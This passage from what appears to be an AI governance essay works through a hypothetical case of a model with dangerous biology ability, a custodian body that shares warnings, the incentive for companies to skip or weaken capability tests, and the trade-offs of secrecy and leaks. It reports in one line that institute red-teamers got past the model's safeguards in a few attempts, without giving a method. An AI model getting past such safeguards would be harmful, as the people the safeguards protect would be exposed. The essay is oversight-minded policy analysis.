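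After one week, the institute has repeated the test with 200 new volunteers and found pass rates of 29 and 7 percent. The two tests combined show a gap of 23 points, give or take about 7, which is above the limit. With the safeguards on, the model refuses most of the requests, but the institute's staff get past the safeguards in 3 of 40 attempts. The custodian and the institute rate the finding as serious. The custodian tells the other five developers what kind of ability to test for and which safeguards helped, without naming Company A or saying how it trained the model. It also tells DNA suppliers which kind of order to check more closely.

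**After one month**, four of the five developers have answered. Two found a similar gap in models they had not yet released, one found nothing, and one is still training its model and has scheduled the test. The fifth has ignored two reminders, so the custodian informs its directors and the government. Company A has decided on its own to postpone its release by three weeks, improve its filters and limit the model's biology functions to customers it has verified. The custodian publishes a one-page summary saying that three members' models exceeded the limit and one member did not reply.

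The case would be different if one of the two developers with a similar result planned to release its model's weights. Filters and customer checks would stop working once the weights were public, so that developer would have to remove the ability, which may not be possible, or keep the weights private. The procedure would give the developer the warning before the release, but couldn't force it to do either.

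### Testing less to avoid knowing

A company that must report dangerous abilities in its models has a reason not to test for them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of revealing such an ability. Reporting it and delaying the release would cost the company 50, while knowing about it is worth 20, because the company can prevent some harm that it would otherwise pay for. A discovery therefore leaves the company 30 worse off, and the average cost of testing is 1 plus a tenth of 30, or 4. The company does better by skipping the test, even though the ability might do enormous harm to everyone else.

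The body can reverse this by treating an untested model as one that has failed. Skipping the test then guarantees the delay and costs the company about 50, so it will test. This works only if the body can impose the delay, or if large customers refuse untested models.

A company may also run the test halfheartedly, with a weak version of the model or too few attempts. The rules should specify how much effort a test requires, and the second tester should sometimes check models that passed as well as those that failed.

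The 2026 cases don't show a company avoiding tests for this reason. Anthropic looked for problems in the records of tests it had already run and published what it found, but a company that had never run those tests would have found nothing. There can also be good reasons to test less for a while. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until it had made them safer. The body should allow such a pause, as long as the company doesn't release the model in the meantime.

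### Rivals, leaks and secrecy

Sharing a finding could speed up the race it is meant to make safer. If Company A's rivals learn that a model has become much better at biology, they may guess that a certain kind of training works and try it themselves. The custodian can leave out the training method, but it has to reveal that the ability exists, since that is the warning. The harm depends on how far behind the rivals are. If they would have reached the same ability in three months anyway, the warning speeds them up only slightly and gives them time to prepare. If one developer is years ahead, it would be better to tell the government and the relevant defenders first, and to warn rivals only when they come close.

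The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one of ten leaks it is about 10 percent. With a hundred recipients, it is about 63 percent. So the full evidence should go to a few named people, and the custodian should write warnings to the wider group assuming they will leak. Some findings are too dangerous to share even this way, and a government may have to classify them.

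A company may withhold details of a weapons finding because they are dangerous or because they are embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell which from a summary. This is the best reason for sending the full evidence to a government institute, whose staff can judge whether the summary is fair. It is also a reason to let employees and outside testers report directly to the custodian. In 2026, the public learned about Meta's and Google's intrusions because people talked to reporters, and a body that relied on its members' managers for all its information would have known no more than the public did.
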